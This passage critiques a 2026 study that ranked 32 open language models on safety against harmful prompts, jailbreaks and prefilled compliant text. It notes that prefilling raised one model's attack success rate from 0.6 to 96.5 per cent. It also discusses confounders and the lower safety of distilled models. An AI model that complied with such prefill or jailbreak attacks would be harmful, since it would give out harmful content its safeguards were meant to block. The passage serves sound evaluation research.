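Comparisons between released models cannot reveal what companies leave undisclosed. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used five sets of harmful prompts, some with jailbreaks, and also added text encouraging the model to comply, either after the prompt or at the start of the response. A response counted as safe only if both its reasoning trace and its answer were safe.

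The three safest models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which reason before answering. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning makes models safer. OpenAI's safety training is another possible explanation, since OpenAI made two of the three. The ranking is not enough to determine which difference matters, because the models also differ in pre-training data, architecture, release date, training method and how much effort their developers put into safety.

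Some other results also fit poorly with the idea that reasoning simply makes models safer. Gemma-3-27B-IT, an ordinary chat model, was among the five safest. Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct and GLM-4.5-Air did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was more than a year older.

The ranking also depends heavily on one kind of attack. For each model and test set, Li and colleagues used the result from whichever added text made the attack most successful. In one case, starting the response with encouraging text raised the attack success rate for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct from 0.6 to 96.5 per cent. A model can therefore refuse almost every ordinary harmful request and still rank near the bottom. RECAP trains models to resist this kind of attack, but most other safety rewards do not address it directly. The ranking also does not account for over-refusal.

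The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek's distilled models and the models they were built from. The distilled versions were consistently less safe, and because each pair shares a starting point, the additional training is a likely cause. That training was entirely supervised, so the comparison cannot show whether rewards work better than imitation. Testing that would require a second set of models trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting points and with the same prompts.
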